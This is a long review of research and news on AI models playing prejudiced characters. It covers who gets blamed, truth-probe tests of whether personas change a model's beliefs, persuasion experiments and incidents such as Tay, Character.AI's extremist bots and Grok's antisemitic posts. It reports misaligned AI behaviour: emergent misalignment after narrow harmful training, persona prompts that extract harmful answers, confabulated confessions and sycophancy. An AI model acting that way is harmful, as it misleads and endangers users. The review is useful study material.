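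Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between blaming the AI and seeing minds in AI systems, with correlations of about 0.1. They asked about the AI systems participants use in daily life, while Joo's participants judged the AI that had done wrong, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. People may see no mind in their own chatbot and still see one in an AI that has just behaved badly.

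None of the accidents involved offensive speech. If the same pattern holds there, a company that answers complaints about the landlord by saying that a language model has no opinions would shift some of the blame to itself and some to the novelist. However, *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) argues that prompters and the people who design a model share responsibility for its output, and that sharing it does not make either less responsible.

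No published experiment appears to have tested whether knowing the prompt changes how people judge a language model's offensive output. The nearest evidence is how people react when users are visibly involved.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages on Twitter within a day of its release in 2016. In *Talking to Bots*, Neff and Nagy (2016) collected 1,000 tweets about its behaviour and found two broad reactions. Some people saw Tay as a victim, a naive program that repeated what users had taught it. Others saw it as a threat and compared it to the killer machines of science fiction. The first group took the chatbot's situation into account and blamed the users, or humanity, rather than Tay. Neff and Nagy did not report how many tweets took each view. They also chose tweets that discussed Tay's actions and personality, so they may have missed people who only blamed Microsoft.

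Participants in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) discussed conversations in which an AI behaved badly. In every scenario, some of them also blamed the person talking to the AI, asking why that person hadn't walked away, shut it down or switched to another one. Others blamed the programmer. Both studies suggest that showing the friend the novelist's request could shift his anger from the AI to her.

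The novelist may get some protection from the fact that she used an AI. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, asked people to imagine that a friend had sent them a message after a neighbourhood event went badly. The message either apologised or blamed them, and some versions carried a label stating that AI had helped to write it. Participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write like that, and the researchers combined the two ratings into a score:

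$$\text{evidence of warmth} = \frac{\text{likelihood for a warm person}}{\text{likelihood for a warm person} + \text{likelihood for a cold person}}$$

A score of 0.5 means the message reveals nothing about the sender's warmth. The label made the apology weaker evidence that the friend was warm, and the blaming message weaker evidence that he was cold. By the same logic, people who know that an AI wrote the landlord's speech should hold it against the novelist less than if she had written it herself. Khadpe and colleagues studied only judgements of the human sender, so their results don't show whether people would suspect the AI instead.

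## Tests of whether a language model adopts its character's beliefs

Readers may misread the landlord and still be right to suspect that the AI agrees with him. Asking the model won't settle this, because its answer is also text produced in whatever role it has at the time. Researchers can instead examine the model's internal activity as it processes a claim, and check whether taking on a character changes which claims it treats as true. If playing a bigot did change this, reading the bigot's speech as the AI's own view would be less of an error.

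### How a truth probe works

As a language model reads a sentence, each of its layers turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers. A *truth probe* is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to tell true sentences from false ones. To build one, Sturgeon and colleagues gave a model 800 true and 800 false statements of plain fact and recorded the numbers at the last token of each. They then found a set of weights that made the following sum high for true statements and low for false ones:

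$$\text{score} = b + w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n$$

Here $h_1$ to $h_n$ are the model's internal numbers, $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the weights and $b$ is a constant. Once the weights are set, researchers can score statements that weren't used to build the probe. To compare models, Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Training can change how a model encodes truth, so they built a new probe for each model they retrained.

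A probe of this kind, built from plain facts, could score the landlord's statement that families of a certain faith fall behind on the rent. But it offers no standard for judging his moral opinion that a man may decide who lives under his own roof.

### Prompted and trained characters

Sturgeon and colleagues tested 15 characters from the past. Ten were real people, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they used 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin's first set included the claim that light travels through a "luminiferous aether". Both sets are false today, so if only the first moved towards "true", the likely cause would be the character's outlook rather than general confusion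 about facts.

The main model was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. When a prompt described the character's identity, era and manner of speaking, the model answered as that character every time the researchers asked for its name, birthplace or occupation. The prompt had much less effect on the model's internal representations. The character's false beliefs scored somewhat higher than the matched falsehoods, but they remained close to other false statements and did not reach the range of true ones.

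The researchers also trained models to be the characters. In a lighter method, they trained the model on 300 answers written in the character's voice. In a deeper one, they started with a short document describing the character's worldview, trained the model to prefer replies that fit that worldview, and then trained it on self-descriptions written as the character.

For contrast, the researchers included *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on narrow harmful material makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. They trained these models on bad medical advice. The models had no historical character, so the researchers scored other falsehoods, such as Holocaust denial and praise for Hitler.

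They also tested behaviour. They made the model state a false belief, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test they asked a question whose answer depended on the belief. The results for Llama were:

| Training | Movement towards "true" (0 to 1) | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
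| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After the lighter training, the model usually withdrew the character's false claims when challenged, often while still speaking as the character. It defended true statements from the same era 65% of the time, so it was not giving in to every challenge. A novelist who disputes the landlord's figures might find that the landlord concedes sooner than a real bigot would. However, most of the claims tested were outdated science and history, not prejudice.

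The deeper training had more effect, and the table probably understates it. The 0.12 comes from layer 30 of the model's 80 layers, while the 0.28 comes from layer 56. At layer 56, deeper training moved the character's false beliefs 0.20 further towards "true" than the matched falsehoods. Layer 56 is also the more reliable layer to measure, because Sturgeon and colleagues found that a probe built on plain text worked well in a chat at that layer but did no better than chance between layers 24 and 30. The deeply trained models also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

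The 56% for emergent misalignment covers 13 kinds of false statement, including ordinary factual errors. The model defended all of them at high rates, so the figure shows that it became more stubborn in general, not that it became bigoted. The probe gives more specific evidence. Denials of historical atrocities moved 0.29 towards "true", while ordinary factual errors moved only 0.01. Claims that some races or one sex are innately less intelligent, which are closest to the landlord's prejudice, moved 0.13 in Llama, and 0.25 and 0.05 in two other models.

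### Why a request makes a difference

The *persona selection model*, which treats the Assistant as a character that training refines, gives a reason to expect prompting and training to have different effects. Marks and colleagues suggest asking, for any training example, what sort of character would give that reply to that request. Training on the example then makes the Assistant more like that character. Someone who slips security flaws into code unasked is probably careless or malicious, so a model trained on such code may turn malicious in other ways. But if the user asks for insecure code, writing it shows only that the Assistant follows instructions. Models trained on the same code with that request added did not become broadly misaligned.

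In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) compared models before and after harmful training and found that a "toxic persona" feature controlled the bad behaviour most strongly. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), this feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the text the model first learned from. This fits this account, since the harmful training seems to have made the Assistant more like characters the model could already play. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with only a few hundred harmless examples.

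By this reasoning, an operator risks changing the Assistant itself by training a companion app on thousands of bigoted replies if nothing in the training text shows that anyone asked for a character. Only describing the bigot in a prompt carries much less risk. But no one has run this comparison with a prejudiced character, and the historical characters in the study by Sturgeon and colleagues were mostly not hateful.

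### Whether the probes measure belief

Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may measure how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. One check tested whether the probe scores predicted behaviour. After the lighter training, the model defended about 7% of claims that scored well below average and 27% of those that scored well above it. The scores therefore predicted behaviour, but only weakly.

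In September 2026, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues published a harder test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They prompted three models to play 15 characters who reject established facts, including a flat-earther, a phrenologist and a loyal Party member from George Orwell's *1984*, and collected 8,916 answers from the models in and out of character. They then placed a true and a false answer after the same character prompt and checked which one a probe rated as truer. A score of 1 means the probe always rated the true answer higher, and 0.5 means it did no better than chance.

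Many existing probes did badly on Llama. One fell from 0.90 to 0.33 once both answers followed the same prompt, which suggests that it had been responding to the prompt rather than the answer. The probe most like the one in the historical study scored 0.61. It scored only 0.07 in another test, where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it, so it was largely tracking obedience to instructions. A model that gives a flat-earther's answers is obeying its prompt, so this flaw would make the probe rate a character's falsehoods as truer than it should. The flaw could explain the small effect of prompting found in the historical study, but it gives no reason to think the true effect was larger.

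Because a probe that barely works might miss a real change, the replacement built by von Klinski and colleagues is important. They added training examples in which the model had been told to answer wrongly, so that obeying and telling the truth required different answers. The new probe scored 0.98 on Llama, even with the character prompt in place. While the model spoke as a flat-earther, its internal activity still distinguished the claim that the Earth is round from the claim that it is flat. This is the best evidence so far that a short prompt leaves the model's knowledge of facts intact, though von Klinski and colleagues expect that such probes have other flaws not yet found.

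Longer conversations may have more effect. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed scripted chats to a Google model as though it had taken part in them. In one, the AI began by praising the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. Afterwards, the model's internal activity still distinguished true from false answers to basic science questions, but the pattern was reversed for questions about the conversation's topic. The model answered 78% of the chakra questions correctly before the chat and none after it.

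Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, not a change of belief. When they replayed an argument between two AIs over whether they were conscious, the pattern flipped each time the model switched sides, which suggests that it didn't reflect a settled belief. The shift was also much weaker when the model had only told a science-fiction story. Voicing a landlord in the first person for an hour's chat could therefore affect the model's internal activity more than writing a chapter about him, at least while the chat lasts.

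### What playing a character costs

Playing a character can change how a model behaves even when the model still gets its facts right. Lu and colleagues mapped 275 kinds of character, from consultants to ghosts, in three models and could measure how far each character moved a model away from the Assistant.

They then gave a model a role, asked it an unrelated question, and followed up with a harmful request, such as how to carry out a ransomware attack. The further the role moved the model from the Assistant, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance therefore accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. The choice of character also matters, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel that was about equally far from the Assistant.

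Some of the prompts in a related test resembled the landlord example. One told Llama to be an author who favours the subjugation of women, then asked how to design institutions around women's "limitations". The model proposed restricting women to advisory roles in politics. When the researchers pushed its internal activity towards the Assistant, it proposed education and training instead. Prompts like this one, written to extract harmful answers, drew them 65% to 89% of the time, against at most 4.5% for the same questions without a role. So although the model may not share the bigoted character's beliefs, a real landlord who asks the character for advice on choosing tenants could get worse advice than the Assistant would give him.

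Danilov and colleagues found that strong emotion from users could make a model depart from its usual voice, and Lu and colleagues saw the same in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Models also drifted when users pressed them about their own awareness or asked for a particular authorial voice. They stayed close to the Assistant persona when helping with code, and practical questions tended to bring them back to it.

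Models also tend to play villains badly. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked leading models of the time to play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. An AI judge deducted points whenever a reply didn't fit the character's listed traits.

| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
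| Villains | 2.62 |

Scores fell most sharply at the egoists, who are selfish but don't set out to harm anyone. Models lost the most points on traits such as hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness, and they often replaced scheming with open aggression. Asked to write a tense negotiation between two manipulative rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match. The same change would spoil the courteous landlord, because the novelist wanted him to sound reasonable.

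Yi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to safety training, which discourages deceit. This is plausible but unproven, because they did not compare the same model with and without that training. Another possible explanation is that villains are rarer in fiction. They made up only 2.6% of the characters in the collection the researchers drew on. But rarity can't explain the drop in scores for egoists, who outnumbered the paragons in that collection. The scores measure how well a model plays a character, so neither a clumsy nor a convincing portrayal of a bigot proves whether the model shares his opinions.

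A bigoted character is therefore weak evidence of what the model itself represents as true if it exists only in a prompt, and stronger evidence if an operator trained it into the model. A user can't tell from the chat window which kind of character they are talking to. These tests also don't measure what the user will conclude. People who watched a robot argue an assigned position were confident about what it believed, though they knew nothing about how it worked.

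## Experiments on attitude change after talking with an AI that speaks for someone

The landlord's words could still change the mind of the person talking to him, whatever they reveal about the model. To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign some people to talk with the landlord and others to chat about something else, then ask everyone what they think of the families he turns away. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with an AI playing a prejudiced or mistaken character, whether for entertainment, teaching or training.

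The closest training study is *I followed what felt right, not what I was told* (2026). Participants talked with an AI character who had a disability, and one randomly assigned group also saw a coach window that suggested replies prejudiced against disabled people. The prejudice therefore came from an adviser rather than the character. *Empowering Medical Students to Respond to Discriminatory Comments from Patients* (Alexander, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes the sort of lesson in which an AI could play the bigot, but the paper is about preparing students for real patients.

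The best available evidence comes from experiments in which AIs spoke for a political party, a group of foreign students or one side of an argument.

### Talking with the other party

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had American Democrats and Republicans chat with an AI that spoke as a typical member of the opposing party. They told the AI which party it belonged to but did not script its positions. Across five studies with 3,960 people, they measured how willing participants were to have such conversations and, on a scale from 0 to 100, how warmly participants felt towards the other party afterwards.

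| Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 608 from both parties | AI or human partner from the other party | Would accept 5.1 minutes of an unpleasant task to avoid the AI, 9.7 to avoid the human |
| 500 from both parties | Before and after a ten-minute chat about the environment | Warmth rose by 4.3 points |
| 679 Democrats | AI Republican, chat about cats and dogs, or a video game | Warmth of 29.2, 17.0 and 17.1 |
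| 1,069 from both parties | Five-minute chat about immigration, or about cats and dogs | 67% and 61% then chose to talk to a real member of the other party |
| 1,104 Democrats | Five-minute chat about the environment, or about cats and dogs | Warmth 9.8 points higher at once, 1.0 point higher a week later |

The unpleasant task was reflecting on one's own death. The averages exaggerate how much the typical person preferred the AI, because a minority who badly wanted to avoid a human partner produced most of the gap. The medians were close, at 3.0 minutes for the AI and 3.4 for the human.

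The control conversations are the best feature of the design. In the cats-and-dogs chat, participants used the same interface, but the AI debated which animal makes the better pet and avoided politics. They felt no warmer towards Republicans than people who had spent ten minutes playing Space Invaders. The pleasure of chatting with an AI therefore can't explain the increase, which must come from something about talking with a Republican character.

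Lira Luttges and colleagues think the character worked by contradicting stereotypes. In the second study, they asked Democrats to guess how a typical Republican would answer six questions about buying environmentally friendly products. The guesses averaged 2.16 on a five-point scale, while real Republicans averaged 3.73. The AI Republican scored 3.08, so it was a caricature, but a milder one than the Democrats imagined. After the Democrats talked with it, their guesses became more accurate, and those whose guesses improved most also tended to warm most toward Republicans.

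Republicans' guesses about Democrats also improved, which is harder to explain because their average guess was already closer to the truth (0.19 points away) than the AI Democrat was (0.43 points away). But individual guesses varied widely, so the AI may still have been closer to the truth than many of the people it talked to.

The researchers also had a language model rate all 4,012 chatbot conversations from the last four studies in the table. On a scale from 1 to 5, the AIs speaking for a party averaged 2.83 for content that contradicted stereotypes, against 1.33 for the cats-and-dogs AIs. Differences in friendliness and empathy were smaller and less consistent. The stereotype comparison is weaker than it looks, because an AI discussing cats has little opportunity to contradict a stereotype about Republicans. The link between better guesses and greater warmth is more informative, but it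 is a correlation. The studies did not assign any participants to an AI Republican who confirmed the stereotype, which would have tested the explanation and been much more like the landlord case.

Most of the warmth disappeared within a week. The remaining difference of 1.0 point was not statistically significant. In a rank-based analysis, which suits data with many ratings near zero, about a fifth of the effect remained. The effect seemed to last longer among strong partisans, but the planned test of that difference was not significant.

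These results concern feelings about the group the AI spoke for, but the main worry about the landlord is his effect on feelings about the group he speaks against. If contradicting stereotypes is what changes attitudes, a reader who imagines every bigot as crude and hostile might warm to the landlord because he is courteous. That would improve her view of men like him, but might not worsen her view of the tenants.

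### Setting the words aside because an AI said them

In *GroupEnvoy*, Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent to speak for three Chinese students at Japanese universities. The agent drew on a transcript of the students' discussion and on what they had written about themselves. Seventeen Japanese students, in groups of two or three, then planned how Japanese and Chinese residents could get along in a fictional dormitory. Nine consulted the agent for half an hour, and the other eight read the same material in a document.

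Students in both conditions became less anxious about dealing with Chinese students and felt they understood them better, but no difference between the conditions was statistically significant. On a seven-point scale, anxiety fell by 1.17 points among students who used the agent and by 0.34 among those who read the document. Hata and colleagues suggest that a larger study might confirm an advantage for the agent. But the agent's users started out more anxious (5.30 against 4.40) and both groups ended at nearly the same level (4.13 and 4.06), so the larger fall may only reflect the higher starting point.

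In the interviews, which are more useful here than the scores, three of the nine students who used the agent said they changed their minds less because it was an AI. One said her preconceptions had softened only a little because "this was ultimately an AI, not the actual person". Another doubted that she understood the Chinese students any better after hearing an AI summarise them. Readers of the document found it easier to imagine the students as individuals.

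These participants discounted the agent's account of life as a Chinese student in Japan because it was testimony, worth hearing only from people who had lived that life. The landlord's remark that his tenants fall behind on the rent is also testimony, and users have very good reason to ignore it because he is only an AI. But his claim that a man may decide who lives under his own roof is an argument, and its force doesn't depend on who makes it. Users may therefore find his principles harder to dismiss than his stories. Hata and colleagues questioned the students only on the day of the experiment, so their study can't show whether the discounting wore off.

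### How far a chatbot can move an opinion

The effect of chatbots instructed to persuade is much better established. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. They told the models to argue for a particular position. Participants moved an average of 9.4 points towards that position on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points.

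The models persuaded people mostly by giving them information. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible, and conditions that produced more checkable claims were generally more persuasive. In the most persuasive setup, about 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Inaccuracy didn't seem to make the models more persuasive, though, since telling one model to make things up did not significantly increase its effect. This suggests that a landlord character who cites figures about unpaid rent would be more persuasive than one who sneers, whether or not his figures are true.

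A month after talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift. In the party experiments, a much smaller share remained after a week, perhaps because warm feelings about a group fade faster than the effect of an argument about policy.

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 83 people whether economic growth helps protect the environment, then had them discuss it with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, always agreed, or gave arguments on both sides. Afterwards, 59% of those who talked to the disagreeing chatbot changed their answer, compared with 33% for the agreeing chatbot and 31% for the balanced one. Only the difference between the disagreeing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. A change could be as small as moving from "agree" to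 "not sure", and because every participant talked to a chatbot, the study can't show how many would have changed their answer anyway.

Participants trusted the disagreeing chatbot less than the others, but often thought its reasoning was strong. A chatbot can evidently change someone's answer even if they distrust it. The novelist could dislike the landlord, know he is unreliable and still find one of his arguments hard to rebut.

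### Chatbots whose views were closer to the landlord's

Most of these chatbots defended ordinary policy positions or spoke for people the researchers wanted others to like. Two experiments used a less sympathetic position.

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (*The AI's Poker Face*, 2026) had British adults talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for up to 12 minutes. They instructed the AI to hold that feminism had gone too far or that it had not gone far enough, or they gave it no position. They never told it to persuade anyone, so this setup is more like ordinary role-play than the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are. The 616 participants rated their opinion before and after on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). A control group only recorded a short statement of their views.

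| AI's instructions | Shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Hold that feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 points towards "not far enough" |
| No position | 0.37 points towards "not far enough" |
| Hold that feminism has gone too far | 0.38 points towards "too far" |

The last shift is small compared with not talking to an AI at all. But someone who didn't talk to the sceptic might instead have talked to the AI in its usual voice, and the gap between those two conversations is about 0.75 points.

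The AI also argued its sceptical position badly. When users disagreed, it engaged with their stated reasons in only about a quarter of conversations, compared with 83% when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough. It hedged and changed the subject more often. Frantzi and colleagues suspect that the instruction conflicted with the model's own leanings, but acknowledge that there may be fewer good arguments for the sceptical side. A model that played a character fully might do better. Many Britons hold the sceptical view, so it is a contested opinion and not necessarily a prejudiced one.

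In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026) tested a position closer to the landlord's. They analysed the answers of 658 white Americans who had exchanged five rounds of messages with GPT-4o. In one condition, the researchers told the AI to persuade people that immigrants from Latin America were a separate group whose values and customs might be incompatible with American society. In a second, it argued that immigrants and other Americans shared a single identity, and in a third, that they shared an identity while keeping distinct ones of their own. A control group talked about technology.

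People who talked with the divisive AI did not differ significantly from the control group in how much they saw immigrants as a separate group, in their beliefs about diversity, or in their willingness to help. Both inclusive AIs made people less likely to see immigrants as separate, by about 0.3 standard deviations. The results don't rule out a harmful effect of the divisive AI of up to about 0.17 standard deviations (calculated from the reported figures), roughly half the size of the inclusive AIs' benefit.

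The average effect could be null because some people moved towards the AI's view while others moved away from it. Jeboda and colleagues checked whether effects depended on political orientation and personality, and found them largely consistent, which is some evidence against this. A more serious weakness is that they dropped participants who afterwards misdescribed what the AI had talked about. This removed 8% of the divisive condition and 2% of the control group, but a quarter to a third of the inclusive conditions, so the groups may no longer have been fully comparable. The AI also argued as a chatbot, without a character, historical period or story.

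### Whether a bigoted character would move people more or less

The landlord would probably shift most users' opinions by less than the 9.4 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found, because nobody has told him to persuade and most users will dislike what he stands for. But some features of role-play could increase his influence.

Unlike a written message, an AI character can respond to what the user says. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message when GPT-4o wrote both, and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. Some of this advantage may be due to length, because the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Giving the models information such as a person's initial opinion, age and politics increased the shift in attitude by only 0.43 points on average, and no method of doing so added more than one point. A companion app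 that remembers a user's life might therefore be only slightly more persuasive for it, although months of personal conversations could reveal more than a questionnaire.

A companion might also strengthen a prejudice by agreeing with it. To test this, Frantzi and colleagues identified conversations in which the AI was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or didn't really challenge them. Sycophancy made no difference to how far opinions moved, but users felt they agreed more with a sycophantic AI and found it more persuasive. However, the AI was sycophantic in at least 87% of conversations in every condition, which left few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison. Song and colleagues also included an agreeing chatbot, but their study can't show whether it strengthened existing views. They sorted answers into support, opposition or no clear position, so a person who became more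 certain of an existing view counted as unchanged.

That study did find an effect on how people treated the next person they talked to. Participants then discussed the same topic with a research assistant who disagreed with them. Those who had used the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement with the research assistant in 49% of exchanges, compared with 31% among those who had used the disagreeing one. If this carries over, a man whose bigoted companion always takes his side might be more agreeable the next time somebody objects to his views.

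Repetition could matter more than anything in a single chat, because companion users can return every day, before the effect of the previous conversation has worn off. Lira Luttges and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would build lasting warmth. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had Americans argue about politics with an AI that took the opposite side, in two sessions two weeks apart. Participants who defended their own opinions became slightly more inclined to consider other people's perspectives during the first session, but the second produced no further increase. This is mild evidence against a steady build-up, though the topics changed between sessions and two conversations are too few to represent daily use.

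The novelist, however, knows why the landlord talks as he does, because she asked the AI to write him that way. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that showing people a persuasive chatbot's instructions roughly halved its effect. But those instructions revealed a campaign whose purpose had been hidden, and the novelist has no campaign to resist.

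Writing the scene could even shift her towards the landlord's view, since people who compose arguments for a view they reject sometimes persuade themselves. Zhu and colleagues tested something similar by making some participants argue against their own opinion while the AI defended it. These participants shifted less than those who defended their own opinion against the AI, and no more than people who wrote an essay alone. Only 58 people wrote essays, so the comparison with them is rough. Still, a user who plays the landlord while the AI plays a tenant may be less likely to drift towards the landlord's view than one who argues with an AI playing the landlord.

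The landlord may also put people off. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had 336 people talk with chatbots that argued from political values. Its analysis of the conversations suggests that people with moderate views were easier to convince, while those with more extreme views sometimes dug in when the chatbot disagreed. But initially disagreeing with an AI gives people little protection against being persuaded by it. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who initially opposed the AI's position moved 15.2 points towards it, more than the average participant, partly because they had further to go.

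Those people heard civil arguments about policy, and none of these experiments used a speaker whom most participants found repellent. A crude bigot might well drive users away from his opinion. The courteous landlord's effect is harder to predict, because he voices an objectionable opinion in the same reasonable manner as the chatbots that changed people's minds.

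## Public incidents and developers' rules

The people in those experiments all talked to the AI themselves, but many people first see an AI's offensive remark in a news story or a stranger's post. Journalists documented several such cases between 2023 and 2026. An app called Historical Figures Chat let users talk to imitations of famous people, including leading Nazis. Users of Character.AI built and shared extremist characters. Meta ran a character called Liv whose remarks about her creators embarrassed the company. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, caused outcries in July 2025 and March 2026.

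| Incident | Who shaped the words | What cue people could see | Whom critics blamed | How the company answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical Figures Chat | The app's developer and the users who asked questions | A character's name and a warning about accuracy | The app's developer | He said he deleted hateful replies, and defended evasive ones |
| Extremists on Character.AI | Users who built characters, and users who talked to them | A character's name and description | The builders and the platform | It said its terms forbade hate speech and extremism |
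| Liv | Meta and the journalist who questioned her | An AI label on her profile | Meta | It removed the accounts and cited a bug |
| Grok, July 2025 | xAI's instructions and users' posts | Nothing to suggest a character | xAI | It apologised and blamed outdated code, while Musk pointed to users' prompts |
| Grok, March 2026 | Users who asked for vulgar posts | The request in the thread | X | It investigated and took posts down |

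### Characters that users asked for

Sidhant Chadda, a software engineer in San Jose, released Historical Figures Chat in January 2023. The app used GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to imitate more than 20,000 people, including Hitler, whom users had to pay to talk to. The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* (2023) reports that each conversation opened with a warning that it might not be historically accurate. But according to the app's description in Apple's app store, users would feel they were "really talking to these historical figures".

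Much of the criticism was that the characters sounded too decent. The simulated Heinrich Himmler said he regretted that his actions "went much further than I intended", The Washington Post reported in *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History*. The simulated Henry Ford told Zane Cooper, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, that he deeply regretted his antisemitic articles. Cooper compared the characters to ghosts who had all hired the same public relations firm. The simulated Hitler called the murder of the Jews "a terrible mistake" but also "necessary", according to The Jerusalem Post, which notes that there is no evidence the real Hitler regretted it.

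Chadda's safeguard may have contributed to this. He told NBC News that he deleted any reply he detected as racist, sexist or hateful, and NBC's reporters got an error message when they asked the Nazi characters for their general views on Jews. Such a filter removes openly antisemitic replies but not evasive ones. GPT-3 may also have tended to avoid playing villains, as later models did in tests by Yi and colleagues.

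Chadda also defended the evasions, arguing that politicians don't always tell the truth, so a Himmler who denied his part in the Holocaust could be realistic. That would work in a novel whose readers know the history, but students using the app to learn it cannot tell whether the character is lying or the software has made a mistake. A UNESCO report, summarised in IHRA's *New UNESCO report warns that Generative AI threatens Holocaust memory*, criticised the app for falsely claiming that Joseph Goebbels was not intentionally involved in the Holocaust.

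The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, worried instead that pretend conversations with Hitler would give bigots material. It asked the developers to consider removing the Nazis. This conflicts with Cooper's complaint, because a more accurate Hitler would give bigots more material. Cooper and the ADL objected because of what the app might teach people or because it might please bigots, but neither suggested that Chadda or GPT-3 agreed with Hitler.

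Users wrote the characters on Character.AI. Jonathan Hall, the British government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, visited the site posing as an ordinary member of the public. One character, whose creator described him as a senior leader of Islamic State, glorified terrorism, as he was built to do, and tried to recruit Hall. Hall also made an Osama bin Laden character, which didn't stay online for long. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, calls the experiment "crude but telling" and notes that Hall was careful not to say the threat had already materialised.

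The Independent quotes Hall as saying that "only human beings can commit terrorism offences" and that it is hard to identify a person who could be legally responsible for what a chatbot generates. One user writes the character's description, another steers the conversation, and the model produces the sentence. DIGIT also reports his explanation that users can't be certain what the AI will generate, so responsibility may be shared and still hard to attribute.

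Users who think the creator of a character like this approves of it may be right. An article in the AI Incident Database describes characters based on a real school shooter, one of which had more than 27,000 chats. Their creator's profile called them educational and historical, but they appeared as siblings, online friends and "besties". Users who suspected the creator of admiring the killer were probably right, and the profile's description would have misled anyone who trusted it.

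Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), its announcement, attributes the filing to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and does not single out extremist characters. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Dupré, 2026) recounts a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy after months of intimate conversations with the site's characters, rather than over extremist characters. The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence about what bigoted characters cost a company. According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), a court approved the sale procedure on 4 November. Character.AI has said it will close the platform if nobody makes a workable offer.

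### A character treated as a witness

Liv was one of 28 AI characters that Meta launched in 2023. Her Instagram profile described her as a Black, queer mother of two. In January 2025 the *Washington Post* columnist Karen Attiah asked who had made her, and Liv answered "10 white men, 1 white woman, and 1 Asian male". Attiah then asked why people should engage with her if her whole concept was inaccurate and disrespectful. Liv replied that her existence "currently perpetuates harm".

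People made a related mistake about Liv, who wasn't bigoted, when they treated a character's lines as inside information. Ma (2025), in *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them*, uses the words "admitting" and "acknowledged" for what Meta's characters said about the company. A language model has no memory of the meetings in which a company designed its character. Unless someone put the facts into its training text or its instructions, it can only produce a plausible answer, and Attiah's questions made a confession plausible. Liv had described herself as Italian American to a white friend of Attiah's. Another character, Grandpa Brian, told CNN that Meta had based him on interviews at a New York nonprofit, which GZERO Media found was not a real organisation.

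Critics had a good case against Meta even without these confessions. The company had presented an invented Black woman to the public, and Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025) reports that people called this "digital blackface". Liv's claim about the number of white men on the team was a separate matter, and Liv was not a reliable source for it. Meta called the characters an early experiment and said it was removing them to fix a bug that stopped users from blocking them. It did not address what Liv had told Attiah.

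### When nobody asked for a character

Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 were not role-play in the usual sense. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes one exchange in which a user asked which 20th-century figure would be "best suited to deal with this problem", meaning Jewish people, and Grok chose Hitler. The question was loaded, and neo-Nazi accounts were goading Grok elsewhere, but this user did not ask it to speak as anyone else. If an AI's own view is whatever it asserts in its usual voice, people who took the post as Grok's view were reading it correctly.

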